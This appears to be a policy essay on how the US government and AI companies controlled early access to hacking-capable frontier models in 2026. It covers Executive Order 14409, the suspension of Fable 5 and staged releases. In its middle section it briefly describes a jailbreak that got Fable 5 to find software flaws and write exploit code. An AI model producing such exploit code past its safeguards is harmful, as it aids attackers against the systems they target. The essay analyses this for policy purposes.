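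Results on CyScenarioBench, a harder set of hacking tasks, are similar. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so later. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly more reliable over long operations, so the first open model to solve a task may not be reliable enough for an attacker who needs it to work every time.

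### What shortens the buffer and what might lengthen it

A developer can withhold a model, but rivals will still learn from published research and from the models it does release. ARI observes that no single developer can control how research, open weights and unauthorised distillation spread capabilities.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can be much cheaper than learning to produce such answers independently. The Decoder reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. It suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was far behind American models at building attacks. This is plausible, because a model can't learn from answers that the stronger model refuses to give. If it is right, staged access gives some protection, since a model open only to vetted organisations produces few answers for a rival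 to collect. The protection didn't last long in this case, as Kimi K3.1 Pro had largely caught up by November.

Theft would end the buffer immediately for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published the weights. Better security could prevent some thefts, but probably not all. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The NCSC found attackers using resold access in autumn 2026. This is easier to deal with than theft, because the developer can close the account once it notices the resale.

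Chip controls could delay the first open model with a given capability, because training it takes a large computing cluster. They do little once the weights are public. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but more realistic as a way to limit who can build the largest clusters. The United States is in a strong position to set that limit. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. American companies argue that if they don't sell chips to a country such as the United Arab Emirates, China will. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner called this argument disconnected from what China can produce.

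Chinese developers have also been able to rent advanced chips in other countries without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule is too new to have affected any of the models discussed here. The gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and 2026 despite earlier controls, though it might have narrowed further without them.

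Companies that publish weights can lengthen the buffer more directly by waiting. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but did not publish its weights until November. If both companies had waited another three months, the Mythos buffer would have been about 50% longer. But Z.ai may see little reason to wait longer, since it presented the release as a benefit to defenders, who it said needed an "open shield", according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

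### Holding back alone

A company that pauses while its rivals continue can lose customers, researchers and influence. The original 2023 text of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, said that they implicitly required the company to pause training if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

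Anthropic argued that pausing while others continued without strong protections could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that it would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic had other reasons besides its rivals. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests rarely gave a clear answer. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed before the results were ready. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards planned for later models.

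The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing protections and promised a risk report every three to six months. It also promised to publish safety goals, which it does not treat as binding.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that rivals are a real problem. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and may encourage other companies to weaken their own rules without disclosing more in return. They also point out that a pause would have shown Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically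 giving up on hard commitments, though he thinks it better to break them openly than silently.

The old commitment was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow.

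Anthropic's argument is much stronger against pausing development unilaterally than against delaying a release. Six weeks after dropping the pledge, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public. It could still use the model internally and sell access to vetted partners, so it gave up some revenue but not its technical lead. But Anthropic controlled the buffer for only 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI named that model alongside Mythos Preview for one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Defenders then depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as on Anthropic continuing to withhold its model.

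Williams and Freund argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's June proposal to let a government agency block dangerous models partly addresses this criticism. Such a US law would bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but it probably could not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights in China.

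## Who chose the first users in the United States in 2026

In 2026 no US law specified who should be the first to use a powerful AI model. Anthropic and OpenAI chose by their own rules, but from the spring onwards federal officials also took part. At first the officials only objected in private. By June they had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users and were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

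### From a private objection to an executive order

About 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more. The White House opposed the plan over concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported on 1 May. On 2 June, Anthropic announced a larger expansion.

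President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. He had been due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before other outside partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found few other changes, and its managing director Sean Cooksey thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight.

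*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order's only guidance on whom to choose is that the partners' early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

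The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. It doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. A developer that gave the government a model on 1 March could give it to partners on 31 March and to the public in May or October.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section setting out the arrangement authorises a mandatory licence. But the order also preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. It therefore offered developers little protection if an agency restricted a model under a different law, as one did ten days later.

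### The order to cut off foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

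That Friday, Anthropic received a directive to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time as 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

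Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's security team reportedly took the problem to the White House (InfoQ, 2026). The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Officials also worried that some of Mythos's users, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China.

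There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a concern. Anthropic itself had judged an earlier Mythos model too dangerous to release. A government can restore access after two weeks but can't undo an attack that a foreign agency has prepared in the meantime. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. The administration also intended the ban to be temporary. InfoQ reported that Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release.

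The evidence about this jailbreak was much weaker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so Chinese intelligence would have had little need for Fable 5 to do this. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry thought the action had a factual basis.

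The government was also using export law, which suited the problem poorly. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, a British hospital would have lost access to Fable 5 while an American criminal kept it.

It is unclear whether export law allowed the order. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, specifically a power over emerging technologies that the department had never used, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Other experts said export rules don't control remote access, which is how people use these models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the department fairly regularly sends companies private letters about particular foreign buyers, but calls an order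 covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented. Anthropic complied, and the controls lasted less than three weeks, which left little time for a court to rule on them.

### How Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter. The annex listed more than 100 organisations, all American, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

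Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because its safety depends mainly on vetting users, and officials could check a list of organisations in two weeks. Fable 5 was open to anyone and relied on filters, so Anthropic had to train a new filter. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

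The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests. Yet Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to the rest of Glasswing's members, including foreign ones. Officials therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after the controls ended.

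### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. Sam Altman told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers had approval at the start and that OpenAI did not name them.

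The government's testing body, CAISI, then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

| Model | What the government did | Who could use it meanwhile | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opposed adding about 70 organisations | About 50 organisations | None | About a month before Anthropic announced an expansion |
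| Fable 5 | Restricted foreign access three days after launch | No customers | 9 June, and again on 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Restricted foreign access three days after launch | No customers, then more than 100 US organisations | None | 14 days for the approved organisations, longer for others |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | About 20 customers at first | 9 July | 13 days |

The delays were short, and nobody has shown that they did lasting damage to either company. They probably did little to help defenders, though. Landolt and colleagues found that a median head start of 12 weeks was best for a single flaw, and 20 customers can't patch much of the world's software in 13 days. The preview makes more sense as time for the government to test the model and for OpenAI to adjust its safeguards, but neither would have required officials to approve each customer.

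OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that the arrangement keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and that it should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI accepted it as the fastest way to a broad release while the government worked out a repeatable process. The company objected to an improvised process in which officials had to clear its customers, not to staged release itself, which it chose for GPT-6 Astra two months later.

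### A review framework that outsiders could not read

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, but the White House would not publish the framework. An official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

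At a meeting on 4 August, selected companies reviewed the White House's AI model evaluation framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor pointed out that companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing what they were joining.

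Some details of the framework leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, because safeguards can change late in development. It also makes a review more likely to delay a model's release, because the developer has little work left in the meantime.

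The framework leaves out open-weight models, for which an early review matters most. One possible defence is that a voluntary American review would burden American open models while Chinese developers ignored it. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

Keeping the test itself secret is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. But this doesn't justify hiding who reviews a model, how long they have or how they choose partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether any foreign governments could be trusted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that more than a month after the meeting, people in the industry still didn't know how to start a review or who would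 see their models.

That day Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts for security, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operation. They argued that sharing the rules with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules. The signatories included both the progressive group Public Citizen and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute.

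### The accord and the releases of the autumn

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".) According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page accord asks the companies for four layers of checks, including reviews by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but described it as only a start.

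On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The agreement is mainly about how companies supervise themselves and doesn't specify who should get a new model first. An auditor could still check whether a company applies its own access rules consistently, if the standards require it.

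Meanwhile, staged releases had become normal. On 1 September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released Astra to selected security customers. Both companies published criteria for their access programmes, an improvement on the June lists. But the government withdrew only partly, as Anthropic reviews each application for its top cyber tier with US officials.

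### Licensing without a law

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the government's actions. The think tank argues that the president took control of the standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, all without authority from Congress. It accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to giving any president this power in secret and without limits.

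After reports that the White House had given OpenAI a "green light", an official said that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. However, Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership.

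Who chose the first users depends on whether OpenAI could have refused the government's request to limit the release. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, which suggests that it didn't co-operate only out of fear (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). But by the launch, OpenAI had seen the government force Anthropic's best products off the market with a single letter, and few companies would have treated the next request as optional after that.

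Declining can also hurt a company that has received no order. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), warns that a developer that stays out of the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of June and early July. Judging whether it still applied in the autumn would require the text of the framework.

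The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. It imagines officials deciding before an election that the Republican National Committee is a trusted partner but the Democratic National Committee is not, or blocking one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. But the order contains no rule against it, and if the list of partners is secret, outsiders might never find out.

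In February, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In June, the Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything described in Amazon's report. The department may have had a good reason for treating the two companies differently, such as Mythos 5's greater hacking ability. But it published no reasons, so people could not tell whether it was retaliating against Anthropic.

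### Allies who lost access overnight

The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Three days after the launch, the US government barred every British citizen from using the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that users in allied countries can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

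The June order treated a British power company the same as a Russian intelligence agency, even though export controls have always treated countries differently. A government may reasonably protect its own citizens first, and an ally's company may have close ties to China. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that access to such models can help cyber defenders worldwide. The United States benefits too, since attackers can reach American companies through foreign suppliers.

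Unpredictable access may also make other countries less willing to depend on American AI. RUSI expects more support for home-grown models in Europe and Britain, and more use of open-weight models in poorer countries. Many of these open-weight models would be Chinese, which would work against the policy's aim of limiting China's influence. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

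RUSI does not object to governments examining models. The EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission's AI Office to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. But that law is public, whereas the American threshold is classified.

### What a fair procedure would need

Anthropic could not have known on 9 June that a narrow jailbreak could lead to a recall, because nobody had published a standard for judging jailbreaks. It has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

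The rule for combining the scores would matter a lot. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5, and a jailbreak scores 1, 1, 5 and 4 because it gives attackers almost nothing new but is easy to use and find. The scores add up to 11 out of 20, which looks fairly serious, but multiplying them gives 20 out of 625, or about 3 percent of the maximum. Multiplying reflects the real danger better, because a jailbreak that adds nothing is harmless however easy it is to use or find. Companies can help design the scale, but the government should make the final choice because companies have an interest in low scores.

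The criteria for choosing early users should also be public. They could cover how many people depend on an organisation, how well it protects its accounts and who owns it. They should also require equal treatment of political parties and competing firms. Officials could wait six months before publishing the users' names, because publishing them immediately might attract attackers.

Time limits should depend on the purpose of the delay. Thirty days is probably enough to test a nearly finished model, given that OpenAI and the government needed only 13 days for GPT-5.6. If the aim is to let defenders fix flaws, they may need months, and far more than 20 organisations should take part. The limit should cover the whole period until public release, including the time when only partners have the model.

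Emergency orders need a separate deadline, because officials sometimes have to act before they can explain themselves. An order could take effect at once but expire after 14 days unless officials gave the company written reasons and an independent reviewer upheld them. Under that rule, the order against Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June, five days before the model returned, unless it had passed review.

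Written reasons would also make problems easier to fix. The June letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the security concern, and at first the company received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It had to work out which report the government meant. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department publish guidance on the nature of the threat, what a company must do about it and whether other models are likely to face similar restrictions. Officials could give any classified details to company staff with security clearances.

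A company also needs to be able to appeal to somebody outside the department. The 2018 act makes this difficult because it exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts and consider giving itself the power to override restrictions. Secrecy is not a convincing reason to rule out review, since judges already examine classified evidence privately in other national security cases.

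Organisations that want to use a model need a simpler kind of appeal. A company that officials rejected for the GPT-5.6 preview might not know that OpenAI had proposed it as a user. The government could at least give rejected organisations its reasons and have a different official reconsider the decision.

Access for foreign users should depend on more than nationality. Lutnick's letter of 26 June moved in this direction by letting approved American organisations give Mythos 5 to their foreign employees. A French engineer could use it at an approved American bank but not at a French one. A better rule would apply the same security criteria to organisations in allied countries, with the help of their national cyber agencies, and exclude organisations controlled by hostile governments. If the United States later had to withdraw access, it could let approved defenders finish fixing the flaws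 they had already found, unless the defenders themselves were the security risk.
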